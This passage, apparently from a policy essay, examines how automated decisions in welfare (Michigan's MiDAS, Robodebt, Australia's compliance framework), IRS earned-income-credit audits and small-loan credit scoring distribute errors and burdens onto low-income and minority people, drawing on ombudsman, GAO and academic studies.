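Innocent people could lose far more than the benefit in dispute. In *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, Carr describes seized wages and tax refunds, repossessed cars, foreclosures and bankruptcies. About 3,000 people shared a $20 million settlement in 2024, after almost nine years. The false findings also brought in money. The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, Michigan Public reports, and the state legislature used $10 million of it to balance the budget. Like the marketplace that keeps a wrongly refused refund, an agency that considered only its own finances would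 have had little reason to look for these errors.

### Was the problem the missing staff or the bad rule?

A later section discusses Carney's argument that frameworks based on ranking risks give a mistaken picture of welfare. But Robodebt and MiDAS do not simply demonstrate what a stakes-tiered rule does, because both used a method that would have produced false results no matter who applied it.

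Most of the known errors in Michigan's cases with staff involvement came from a rule that staff were following. According to the state's progress report, 72 percent of the reversals in these cases came from averaging a claimant's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have done both at the same time. Staff had accepted these findings because averaging was the agency's practice until the US Department of Labor disallowed it. The agency reversed about 20 percent of the remaining cases.

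Australia had a similar experience in 2015, when the department tried a manual version of Robodebt. Staff handled the cases, but they still used the tax office's figures to raise a debt if the recipient didn't respond. Adding reviewers to the later online system would have achieved little if they had followed the same instructions.

A defender of stakes-tiered rules could reasonably say this shows the tiers were not to blame, since a lawful method would have done much less damage even without reviewers. I think that is mostly right about the size of the harm, but the unlawful method and the lack of staff were connected.

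Averaging allowed the department to do without staff. Meers and colleagues call the decision to accept averaged figures fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale, because officers no longer had to obtain payroll records. Under the old process, officers used averaging only as a last resort. Once the department had hundreds of thousands of cases and nobody to investigate them, it routinely used averaging when evidence was missing.

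The department could have set the system to drop cases by default when it lacked fortnightly earnings. Some people would then have kept small overpayments, and the shop worker in the example would have heard nothing more. This default would have needed no reviewers, but it would also have eliminated most of the predicted savings, which is presumably why nobody proposed it.

The way cases were divided between staff and software explains who bore the errors. Officers had already dealt with the largest and most likely debts, using payslips and employers' records. The software handled people with smaller or more doubtful mismatches, who got a less careful investigation because the department could expect to recover less from each of them.

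### Cancelled payments with a person in the process

In a more recent Australian failure, no tier of cases went unreviewed. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, job seekers must attend appointments, apply for jobs and do other set tasks. Private employment companies, called providers, record demerits against people who fail to do so. After enough demerits, a person enters the "Penalty Zone", where a third penalty stops their benefit for four weeks and they have to apply again.

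Before a cancellation, an officer at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If the officer recorded that there was none, the software cancelled the payment. This was lawful until April 2022, when parliament changed "must" to "may" in the relevant law. Officers then also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. Nobody did, because neither the software nor the instructions had changed.

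The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people by July 2024. Another 45 people had their payments cancelled automatically after the head of the employment department had ordered a pause. InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* reports that the department was slow to act once it identified the problem, and that the Ombudsman concluded the department appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers.

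The 964 cases show that a deployer can truthfully report human involvement when the human has answered only one of the two questions that matter. Because a person took part in every case, they don't show that software should never decide small cases alone. The cancellations were unlawful, but a lawful process might still have led to some of them. By December 2025, the department had recommended immediate compensation for 651 people, and 604 of them had received an average of about $1,450.

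According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), First Nations people made up 46 percent of those affected but only 16 percent of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy. The software treated everyone who reached the last step the same way, so the disparity probably arose earlier, when providers set tasks and recorded demerits. An audit of the automated step alone could have missed it.

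The same report contains some of the best evidence that talking to a person can correct a mistake. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had recorded against people in the Penalty Zone, and it rejected 27 percent of them after speaking to the job seeker. The most common reasons were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, such as turning up at the wrong time or place. The officers were correcting decisions made by people, but an automated system using only the provider's record would also have missed the medical conditions.

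These conversations helped most when the job seeker could explain the problem. In three months of 2024, Services Australia decided that 51 percent of the people it assessed were not capable of meeting the requirements in their plans. In 60 percent of those cases, the main reason was something the person had newly disclosed. Someone who was ashamed of being homeless, or who spoke little English, might not have disclosed the problem.

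The conversation also came after the payment had stopped, so it was review rather than escalation, as the first section uses those terms. Software suspended payments to people in the Penalty Zone as soon as a provider recorded a failure, while other job seekers first had five business days to respond. Reviews overturned more than a quarter of the failures, so many people presumably lost income for a time without good reason.

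### Small mistakes in many fortnights

Australian agencies also made a less dramatic mistake, known as apportionment, when calculating fortnightly income. Until December 2020, the law required them to count earnings in the fortnight when the person did the work. If a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights, the agencies often split the pay evenly by day without checking which days the person had worked.

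Suppose a payslip shows $700 for 14 days, seven in each of two benefit fortnights, but the person did all the work in the first week. Splitting the pay evenly puts $350 in each fortnight, when the law required all $700 to be counted in the first. Under the simplified benefit rules in the earlier example, the first payment is then $175 too high and the second is $125 too low. Most of the error cancels out if the person was on benefit in both fortnights, but someone whose claim began in the second loses $125.

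Errors like these, repeated over months or years, could make a debt too high or too low, and the faulty method affected at least 100,000 cases. No plausible money threshold would have sent one of these fortnights to a reviewer. A reviewer probably wouldn't have helped, because the agencies had misunderstood the law and their staff used the same method. Only somebody who checked the method itself against the law would have found the error.

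### When nobody reviews a case and the claimant gains

Automation without review can serve claimants well. Australian benefit recipients have for many years reported their earnings each fortnight online or by automated telephone, and software sets their payment from what they enter. Meers and colleagues compare this favourably with Robodebt because people report recent income, know in advance that they will need the figures, and are current customers the agency can reach. Claimants also get their money sooner than if they had to wait for an officer to process a payslip.

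US states also try to renew cover automatically under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Before asking a person for documents, they check the data they already have. If the data confirm that the person still qualifies, cover continues without a form or an interview. This helps the same kinds of people whom Robodebt harmed, including those who have moved, miss letters or find paperwork difficult. Sending every renewal to a caseworker would make some of them wait and might cause others to lose their insurance.

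The difference is that software renewing benefits on its own can only approve people, like the expense agent in the first section. If it is wrong, the government pays for somebody who no longer qualifies. But people whom the software can't renew still have to provide documents, so those with irregular earnings may benefit less from the automation.

Errors can also favour claimants in systems that calculate amounts. Charette cites an automated system for rating American veterans' disabilities that awarded significantly more than human raters would have. Staff overrode only 2 percent of its 1.4 million ratings. Reluctance to question a computer harmed claimants in Michigan, but here it benefited veterans at taxpayers' expense.

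### How agencies use AI now

Welfare agencies have become more cautious about letting software make adverse decisions. In November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was testing an AI model that chooses which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff make all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), though researchers warn that the selection could disadvantage some claimants.

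Claimants would rather not be selected for human review if their benefit continues without it. This reverses the usual worry about tiers, as when a shop's agent can refuse refunds on its own and customers want their cases to reach a person. Being selected can itself be a burden, because the person has to find documents and answer questions while worrying about the payment. If the model selects some groups too often, people in those groups lose time even when careful staff prevent wrongful cuts.

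Even a fairly accurate model would flag many honest people, because fraud is rare. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claimants are committing fraud, and a model flags 90 percent of them along with 5 percent of honest claimants. It flags 18 people who are committing fraud and 49 who aren't, so 73 percent of its flags are wrong. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, makes a related point to Route Fifty about Michigan's newer system and adds that low fraud rates leave developers with little good data.

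That system reads applications for SNAP, the federal programme that helps people buy food. Michigan's health department told legislators in March 2026 that staff could review relatively few cases by hand, and that the AI tool would scan every case before the money goes out and flag those most likely to contain an error. The tool uses Google's Vertex AI, which supports both generative and other machine-learning models, so it may or may not be a language model. Eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision.

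Michigan's choice of what to look for will affect whose cases get attention. Ranking cases by likelihood of error would send reviewers towards households of one or two people, where most errors occur, while ranking them by money would send reviewers towards bigger households, where the largest dollar errors occur. A household that is getting too little could welcome the attention.

A federal law passed in 2025 requires states to pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, based on their payment error rates. Route Fifty, citing the Brookings Institution, notes that these rates don't count applicants who were wrongly rejected. A state could therefore lower its error rate without finding any of the families it had wrongly turned away.

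## Why are low-income taxpayers audited by automated letter?

The largest cash programme for low-income families in the United States is a tax credit, the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), so the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), checks who qualifies. The EITC tops up low and moderate earnings. It is refundable, so if the credit exceeds the tax a person owes, the government pays them the difference. In 2014, claimants got $2,122 on average, and a family with three or more children could get up to $6,143 (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*).

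A child counts towards the credit only if the child is related to the claimant and lived with them for more than half the year. These rules are hard to apply when children move between relatives. Improper payments are estimated at about 25 percent of the money paid out, so the IRS has good reason to check some claims.

The IRS audits taxpayers either by post or in person. In a postal audit, officially a "correspondence" audit, the IRS writes to ask for proof of one or two items, and no particular employee is responsible for the case. In an office or field audit, an assigned examiner meets the taxpayer and goes through the records. In fiscal 2019, IRS staff finished a low-income postal audit within two hours on average, compared with 11 hours for an office audit and 41 for a field audit, according to *Low-Income Taxpayers Encounter Communication Barriers That Hinder Correspondence Audit Resolution*,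 published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the office inside the IRS that helps taxpayers in difficulty.

### From a letter to a tax bill

Suppose a woman claims a $3,000 credit for a nephew who has lived with her all year. A program called the Dependent Database compares her return with government birth and child custody records, using fixed rules and statistical scores rather than a language model. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, notes in *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024) that the birth records list only parents, so they can't confirm an aunt's claim.

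If a return breaks one of the program's rules, a second model scores the risk that an audit would change it. The IRS then audits returns from the highest score down until it reaches its planned number of audits. Under the model that the IRS used until 2024, a return that broke all the same rules as another return, plus others, could still get a lower score.

The IRS now writes to the aunt for proof that the boy lives with her. About two-thirds of audits of EITC claimants start before the refund goes out, and if hers is one of them, she waits for her money. If she sends documents, an examiner reads them. If she doesn't reply, the Automated Correspondence Examination system proposes to disallow the credit, issues a formal notice of deficiency and closes the case without an examiner ever looking at it. She then loses the $3,000, or must repay it if she has already received it.

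Unanswered cases therefore form a tier in which software makes adverse decisions without human review. As under Robodebt, whether a case leaves that tier depends on whether the affected person manages the paperwork, not on the stakes.

In fiscal 2019, the IRS closed 35 percent of its postal audits of low-income taxpayers without a response, and in about one in seven of those cases its first letter had been returned as undeliverable. Examiners doing field audits must try to trace a taxpayer who has moved, but those doing postal audits don't have to. Staff answered only about 392,000 of the 1.1 million calls from people who phoned for help. The letters were also confusing. In a 2007 survey that former National Taxpayer Advocate Nina Olson describes on the blog Procedurally Taxing, more than a quarter of audited EITC claimants hadn't understood from the first letter that they were being audited.

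### Why the IRS prefers the post

More than half of the IRS's audits of individuals in fiscal 2019 were of people with incomes below $50,000, and the IRS conducted 92 percent of these by mail. Many taxpayers have incomes in that range, so this doesn't by itself prove that the IRS concentrates on poorer people. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* points out that the IRS generally audits a larger share of high earners than of low earners. The exception is people who claim the EITC. In 2014, the IRS audited 1.4 percent of them and 0.3 percent of everyone else.

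The IRS told Congress in 2019 that relatively junior employees can do these audits by post in little time, which makes them "the most efficient use of available IRS examination resources" (quoted in Truthdig's *The Depressing Reason the IRS Prefers to Audit the Poor*). It said that auditing the rich takes senior examiners, who were leaving faster than it could replace them. The commissioner added that junior staff couldn't just take over complex returns, Bloomberg Law reports. Elzayn and colleagues also trace the high audit rate to a 1997 political deal, in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the earned income tax credit in exchange for stricter enforcement.

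The IRS also says that audits by mail burden taxpayers very little. This is plausible for someone who has the right document at hand and would otherwise lose a day's pay to meet an examiner. But in a 2012 Taxpayer Advocate Service study, people who eventually won back their whole credit in Tax Court had contacted the IRS five times on average during the audit, and one had done so 21 times. Olson argues that the IRS measures efficiency by its own costs and leaves out the burden on taxpayers, which is the same omission as in a deployer's review threshold.

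### How a money-based target changes who gets audited

A tax audit, like a Universal Credit review, burdens the person selected. Ranking people by the money at stake can therefore spare those with less, which is the opposite of the usual worry about money thresholds.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) tested this with about 72,000 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014. Random audits reveal errors on returns that the IRS would never have picked, so they show what other selection methods would have found. The researchers trained one set of models to predict the chance that a return understated tax by more than $200, and another to predict the amount. They then used each model to select 0.644 percent of all returns.

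A flexible machine-learning model that predicted the chance of an error concentrated audits on people with lower-middle and middle incomes, and selected nobody from the top fifth. Those audits found $3 billion in unpaid tax. The same type of model, trained to predict the amount of unpaid tax, moved audits towards the highest earners and found $10.2 billion. But 23 percent of its audits found nothing wrong, up from 3.5 percent, and examiners' time cost about six times as much.

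When Black and colleagues fixed the audit budget at $125 million instead of fixing the number of audits, the most profitable choice was to audit low earners almost exclusively. This was because audits in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones.

Suppose a postal audit of a low-income taxpayer costs $25 and brings in $1,000 on average, while an audit of a wealthy household costs $1,000 and brings in $10,000. An agency that can do only one audit should choose the wealthy household. But an agency with only $1,000 to spend can collect $10,000 from that household or $40,000 from 40 postal audits. A money-based objective therefore protects poorer people if the agency ranks cases by the amount at stake, but exposes them if it ranks cases by the return on each dollar spent.

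Black and colleagues note that postal audits are cheap partly because of how the IRS runs them. The agency chose to audit low earners by post and to treat a failure to reply as an admission, which keeps costs down and revenue up.

### Racial disparities in selection

The choice of target also affects which EITC claimants the IRS selects. Elzayn and colleagues examined 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for 2014. The IRS doesn't record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method starts from the Black share of the population, about 12 percent, and adjusts the odds for each clue. If a first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, a surname twice as common and a neighbourhood four times as common, the odds rise 24-fold and the probability becomes 77 percent. (These multiples are invented.)

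This treats the three clues as independent within each racial group, which isn't quite true. The researchers therefore calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one that should understate it and one that should overstate it. They checked these assumptions against North Carolina's voter records, in which people state their own race. Black taxpayers' audit rate was between 2.9 and 4.7 times that of other taxpayers.

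Most of the racial gap in audit rates arose among EITC claimants. Black claimants may have made larger errors, which would explain part of the gap, but they were also audited more often than others who had underpaid by similar amounts. The gap depended on whether a model targeted overclaimed credits, as the Dependent Database does, or all unpaid tax. It made little difference whether the model predicted the chance or the amount of an overclaimed credit.

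| How the IRS would rank EITC claimants | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual practice, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Predicted overclaimed credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Predicted total unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

These are the lower estimates of the gap, and the last two rows are simulations with the same overall number of audits. The gap reverses because the largest sums of unpaid tax come from people with substantial business income who hide so much that they appear to qualify for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black. Mistakes about which children count are more common among Black claimants. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that lower marriage rates are one likely reason, since a person can't claim an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

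Targeting all unpaid tax would thus move scrutiny towards people who earn more than they report. It would also make the total cost of auditing EITC claimants nearly ten times as high, because auditing an EITC return with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. The extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would first need the examiners to do these audits.

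### When silence counts as an error

The IRS judges its selection system mainly by the "no-change rate", the share of audits that leave the return as it was. A low rate is supposed to mean that the IRS is auditing few honest people. GAO found a serious flaw in this measure. When someone doesn't reply to an audit that began before the refund was paid, the IRS withholds the credit and records a change, so the audit counts as a success even if the person was entitled to the money. Between fiscal 2017 and 2022, 25 to 36 percent of the audits selected by the Dependent Database ended without a reply.

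Suppose the IRS audits 1,000 people in each of two towns. In each town, 20 percent of those audited were entitled to everything they claimed, and all of them can prove it if they reply. In the first town, where people often move, 350 of the 1,000 don't reply, compared with 100 in the second.

| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 650 | 900 |
| Audits recorded as "no change" | 130 (13%) | 180 (18%) |
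| Entitled people who lose the credit | 70 | 20 |

The two towns are identical, but the first looks less honest because its no-change rate is lower, and that lower rate hides more mistakes. GAO warned that because the IRS uses past results to plan future audits, it could end up selecting people who tend not to reply. IRS research has found that Black taxpayers are less likely to reply.

IRS officials accept that some people who don't reply are eligible, but they say past research doesn't suggest there are many. They also estimate that counting unanswered audits as errors exaggerates noncompliance about equally for Black taxpayers and others. If so, this practice would explain less of the racial gap than the example might suggest, though eligible people would still lose money. GAO recommended calculating the rate with and without unanswered audits, and the IRS agreed.

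Nobody has a reliable count of people who lose a credit they are owed. Olson's figures imply that in more than 110,000 postal audits of low-income taxpayers in fiscal 2019, the taxpayer never replied. If even a tenth of these people were entitled to what they claimed, the IRS wrongly took credits from more than 11,000 of them.

The IRS had originally closed 44 percent of the mail audits that taxpayers asked it to reconsider in fiscal 2019 because it had no record of a reply or its letter had come back. Some of these taxpayers evidently did want to contest the result. In the 2012 study of people who won in Tax Court, 78 percent eventually produced documents that IRS lawyers or appeals officers accepted. In a fifth of those cases, human examiners had already seen the same evidence and wrongly rejected it. But the study covered only people who won, so it doesn't show how often the IRS is wrong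 overall.

Of the 165,611 completed audits of EITC returns for the 2018 tax year, 28,277, or 17 percent, changed nothing. The share of audited people who had claimed correctly is probably at least that high, because when someone doesn't reply, the IRS counts the audit as having changed the return, even if the claim was correct.

### Fewer audits and fewer examiners

After acknowledging the racial disparity in 2023, the IRS began 86,521 EITC audits in fiscal 2024, down 53 percent from 183,607 the year before, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned two machine-learning pilots, one of which targets business expenses on returns that claim the credit. But TIGTA found that the IRS had set no measurable goal for reducing the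 disparity. GAO reported that an early trial of the new scoring model had produced a lower no-change rate, meaning fewer audits ended without a change to the return, but also a high share of audits that taxpayers didn't answer or answered inadequately. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from taxpayers failing to respond.

Then the IRS lost much of its enforcement staff. The number of employees who audit returns or collect unpaid tax fell from 27,217 at the end of fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, the Journal of Accountancy reports. New audits of people with incomes above $400,000 fell from about 58,000 to 43,000 in fiscal 2025, and new audits of everyone else fell from about 329,000 to 264,000, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). High earners' share of new audits fell only from 15 to 14 percent. These figures don't separate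 EITC claimants from other people at or below $400,000, so we can't tell from them whether the cut in EITC audits has lasted.

The IRS expects to spend $5.1 billion on enforcement in fiscal 2026, 29 percent less than the year before. The reasoning in Black and colleagues' study suggests that a smaller budget makes cheap audits more attractive. Kiplinger expects the agency to target refundable credits for this reason, according to *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*.

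Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that better technology and "this AI boom" can make up for the lost staff. In a January 2026 letter, a group of senators asked for evidence that AI works in complex cases, and for safeguards against a drift towards easy postal audits (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). The effect on low-income taxpayers will depend on which audits AI makes cheaper. Auditing the rich will bring in more for each dollar spent if AI helps examiners untangle a partnership's accounts, but the IRS will have even more reason to send letters about children's addresses if AI mostly speeds up that work.

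## In lending, do small and thin-file borrowers bear more of the machine's errors?

Lenders, like the IRS, handle many cases too small to justify much of an employee's time. But borrowers want a decision on their case, whereas taxpayers would rather avoid one. Automation can harm small borrowers by wrongly refusing them loans, or help them by making their loans cheap enough to process.

There is good evidence that credit scores are less accurate for people with thin files (credit records that cover few loans or few years). But there is also good evidence that when some banks automated the paperwork for small pandemic loans, they lent more to Black-owned firms. This evidence concerns statistical scores and document-processing software, not language-model agents.

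### Who gets a person under three-way routing

Lenders commonly use a score to sort applications into three groups. Software approves the safest applicants and refuses the riskiest, and an underwriter decides the cases in between. Whether an underwriter reviews a marginal borrower's application depends on where the lender sets the two cutoffs.

Suppose a lender automatically approves applicants who score 680 or above, automatically refuses those below 620, and has an underwriter review the rest. An applicant who scores 630 gets a human review. If the lender raises the refusal cutoff to 640 to save staff time, software refuses the same applicant. At the Chinese small-business lender described in an earlier section, most loans went to people whom the model would have refused, so an automatic refusal cutoff could have excluded many of those borrowers.

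For the lender, the best place for the lower line depends on the size of the loan. Suppose a review costs $200, one in five applicants who score between 620 and 640 deserves a loan, and the lender earns 5 percent on each of those loans. A review then earns the lender an average of 1 percent of the loan, which exceeds the cost of the review only for loans above $20,000. A lender that follows this reasoning will have an underwriter review an application for $50,000 but automatically refuse one for $10,000 from someone with the same score.

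Some businesses have no middle band. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) describes data scientists at CarCorp, a company that finds potential customers for car dealers. One of them said if a customer's credit score is below 500, the dealer will "simply kill the deal". The law prevented CarCorp from getting exact scores without the customer's consent, so the team tried to predict which side of 500 each person was on. A colleague warned that two people with the same age, income and housing payment could have wildly different scores. Such a prediction adds its own errors to those already in the score.

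### The $350,000 line in US small-business lending

The US Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees loans that private lenders make to small firms, publishes its size limits. Until March 2026, it screened "7(a) Small" loans, those of up to $350,000, with a FICO business credit score that runs from 0 to 300. Nav's *SBA to Sunset FICO SBSS for Small Loans* reports that the SBA raised the minimum from 140 to 155 in October 2020 and to 165 in June 2025. A firm that met the minimum could avoid a more detailed review, while a firm below it got that review rather than a refusal. This rule was therefore much gentler than three-way routing.

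The SBA said in January 2026 that dropping the required score would let lenders use their own models and "streamline the delivery of small-dollar lending" (Coleman, 2026, *SBA to Eliminate SBSS Scoring System, 7(a) Connect Call on Tues 1/20*). Under the final rules, in the SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), lenders can't rely on a score alone. They must check that the firm's operating cash flow is at least 1.10 times its debt payments and, in most cases, examine two months of its bank activity. A café with $50,000 of debt payments a year needs at least $55,000 of operating cash flow to pass the cash-flow test. If it has $54,000, the lender must process the loan under the procedures for a different type of SBA loan.

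Lenders may still use a scoring model to assess the firm's credit history, as long as it doesn't rely solely on consumer scores. They may also keep using business scoring models for SBA Express loans, which go up to $500,000. The notice doesn't require a person to calculate the ratio or read the bank statements, so a lender could automate much of this work too.

### Why a thin file makes a score less accurate

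In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how well a widely used US credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default for different groups. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to property records and marketing data for 2009 to 2017. Like the researchers who studied tax audits, they used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. For income, they used a credit bureau's estimates.

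Blattner and Nelson estimated whether refused applicants would have repaid by looking at their other debts. They checked whether each mortgage applicant, approved or refused, fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan in the two years after applying. Among people who got mortgages, this measure was closely related to mortgage default.

To compare accuracy, they used the area under the curve (AUC). If we pick one person who defaulted and one who didn't, the AUC is the probability that the score ranks the second person as safer. Coin tosses would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. The AUC was 7 percent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. A separate estimate, based on a model of how lenders decide, put the gaps at 5 and 10 percent.

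Blattner and Nelson attribute these gaps to noise. A noisy score can be right on average for a group but far off for individuals, whereas a biased score is consistently too high or too low for the group. Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores 660 or more, and a group of 100 applicants has 50 good borrowers who should score 700 and 50 risky ones who should score 620.

| How the score treats the group | Good borrowers refused | Risky borrowers approved |
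|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0 | 0 |
| Biased (everyone 50 points too low) | 50 | 0 |
| Noisy (half of each type 60 points too high, half 60 too low) | 25 | 25 |

The lender can fix the bias by adding 50 points to every score. It can't fix the noise that way, because the average score is already correct. The noise also helps 25 risky borrowers get loans they otherwise wouldn't, though any who default may regret borrowing.

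A careful lender will put less trust in a noisy score, which can hurt good applicants in another way. In Blattner and Nelson's model, the lender combines what it knows about the applicant with the average for the applicant's group. If a credit score is the only information about the individual, the lender's estimate is

*w* × score + (1 − *w*) × group average

where *w* = *h*/(*h* + *h*₀). Here *h* is the precision of the score, or one divided by the variance of its errors, and *h*₀ is one divided by the variance of true creditworthiness within the group. A noisier score has a smaller *w*.

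Suppose the cut-off is 660, the group average is 640 and two applicants both score 700. The first has a thick file, so *w* is 0.75 and the lender's estimate is 685. The second has a thin file, so *w* is 0.25 and the estimate is 655. The lender approves the first and refuses the second. If the group average were above 660, giving the score less weight would help low-scoring applicants instead. Under three-way routing, the second applicant would get an underwriter if the middle band started at 640, and an automatic refusal if it started at 660.

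### Refitting the model barely helps

Blattner and Nelson tried two ways to make credit scores more accurate for minority and low-income applicants, and neither did much to narrow the gaps in accuracy, even with flexible machine-learning methods. They trained separate models for these groups, and they reweighted the data so that the groups counted as much as everyone else. Their data covered 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 items from their credit reports. The separate models relied on much the same information in much the same way as a model trained on everyone, so they had little to correct.

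Differences in what the files contained mattered more, accounting for 46 to 53 percent of the gaps. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Scores also worked less well for people who had seriously defaulted before or had never had a mortgage, and both were more common in the disadvantaged groups.

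Most of the remainder came from people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suspected that some of them had missed payments to payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday-loan records didn't reduce the gaps. Poorer and minority households may instead have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder for anyone to predict. If so, fuller credit files would remove only part of the noise.

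These results show a limit to what random checks of automated decisions can achieve in lending. A benefits office that finds errors in irregular claims can correct its method, but a lender that finds its score unreliable for thin files may have nothing better to use unless it gathers new information about the applicant.

### How many refusals would better information prevent?

To estimate how much the noise harms borrowers, Blattner and Nelson needed to know how risky the applicants lenders only just accepted were. They used the timing of bank examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, because banks tend to relax their standards slightly before an examination. If a bank then makes ten extra loans and sees three extra defaults, its marginal borrowers have a default rate of 30 percent. The further this rate is above the average borrower's,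 the better the lender must be at telling risky applicants from safe ones.

In the resulting model, lenders approve about 35 percent of minority applicants and of low-income applicants, but more than half of the applicants outside each group. They also wrongly refuse creditworthy people in both groups more often. If minority applicants' scores were as precise as other people's, their approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap. Nearly half of that gain would come from fewer wrongful refusals.

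Low-income applicants would gain much less. Their approval rate would rise by only 0.8 points, partly because better scores would also identify risky borrowers whom lenders now approve by mistake. The paper's main finding, that equal precision would roughly halve the disparities, doesn't hold for poor applicants' approval rates. The estimates for low-income applicants are also less certain, because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to them. The model also assumes perfect competition between lenders, a strong assumption for the US mortgage market.

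In another simulation, which bears more directly on unreviewed decisions, lenders had to rely on the credit score alone, and the gaps in wrongful refusals grew. The other information lenders use, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value and what they learn from dealing with the applicant, evidently protects some disadvantaged borrowers. A lender that decides small loans on the score alone, and considers the other information only for large ones, would remove this protection from small borrowers. But software could also compare the loan with the home's value, so the simulation supports using more information, not necessarily more human reviewers.

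Errors of this kind can also lead to more errors. Someone refused credit can't build a record of repaying it, so the next lender sees the same thin file. Blattner and Nelson compare this to the way a long spell of unemployment can make it harder to find a job. Setting a threshold as if each refusal were a single small loss leaves out this further harm, which falls on the borrower and not the lender.

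### When automation brought small borrowers in

The best evidence that automation can help low-status borrowers comes from the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), which lent about $800 billion to US businesses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Private lenders handled the applications. The government fixed each loan at 2.5 times the firm's monthly payroll, guaranteed it in full and forgave it if the firm spent the money on approved costs. Lenders mainly had to confirm the firm's payroll and certifications. But they faced 100 or even 1,000 times their normal volume and could choose whom to serve first.

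*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) studies lenders' use of software to take in applications and verify payroll. The software didn't need to predict who would default. Online "fintech" lenders, which had automated the most, made 17.4 percent of the loans in the study but 53.6 percent of the loans to Black-owned firms. Black-owned firms received 26.5 percent of fintech loans and 3.3 percent of loans from small banks, which relied most on manual processing.

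Part of the explanation is the fixed cost of handling a loan. The government paid lenders a fee of 5 percent on loans up to $350,000. A tenth of all PPP loans were for about $4,200 or less, so lenders earned at most about $210 on each, compared with $15,000 on a $300,000 loan. If both take an employee four hours, a busy bank has a reason to start with the larger one. Software makes small loans worth processing, and Black-owned firms received a disproportionate share of them. Automated lenders also served areas with few bank branches.

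These comparisons don't prove that automation caused the difference, because Black owners may have applied to fintech lenders more often. Howell and colleagues therefore examined smaller banks that handed their PPP processing to an outside software company during the programme, and compared how their lending changed with how it changed at similar banks that didn't automate. Automation raised the share of loans going to Black-owned firms by 6 percentage points, from 4.4 percent beforehand. When they compared loans of similar size to similar firms in similar places, the effect was still 4.3 points, so a shift towards smaller loans and a wider range of firms and places explains less than a third of the increase.

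The researchers think less human bias explains some of the rest. The effect of automation was larger in areas with more hostility towards Black people, which they measured with indicators such as racially biased Google searches, tests of bias and housing segregation. Since the government bore the risk of default, lenders had no financial reason to use race to predict who would repay.

However, banks chose whether to automate, and those that did may also have been trying harder to find new customers. Evidence from Lendio, an online marketplace, helps with this problem because Lendio sent about 280,000 completed applications to banks and fintech lenders almost at random, and applicants couldn't choose where theirs went. Black-owned firms were as likely as others to get a loan from fintech lenders, but 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one from conventional lenders. They were also 5.8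 percentage points more likely to end up with no PPP loan from anyone if Lendio had sent their application to a conventional lender.

This is strong evidence that people with less don't always lose when software handles the small cases. For many of these firms, the realistic alternative was a long queue or no loan. Cheap processing made small loans worth making, which is almost the reverse of Robodebt, where it made small debts worth pursuing.

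One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which processes financial documents for lenders and supplied some of the data, and another is an unpaid contractor there. This is a reason for some caution, though the researchers disclose both connections and the main loan records came from the SBA.

A more important limitation is that lenders in the programme didn't need to predict whether a firm would repay, which is the task that thin files make harder. The government guaranteed the loans in full, so a noisy credit score couldn't lead a lender to refuse a good borrower. Howell and colleagues chose the programme because it let them study automated processing separately from automated risk prediction. An ordinary small-business loan involves both. Automation might make the paperwork cheap enough for a lender to consider a $10,000 loan, but the lender might then wrongly reject the applicant because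 of a noisy score.

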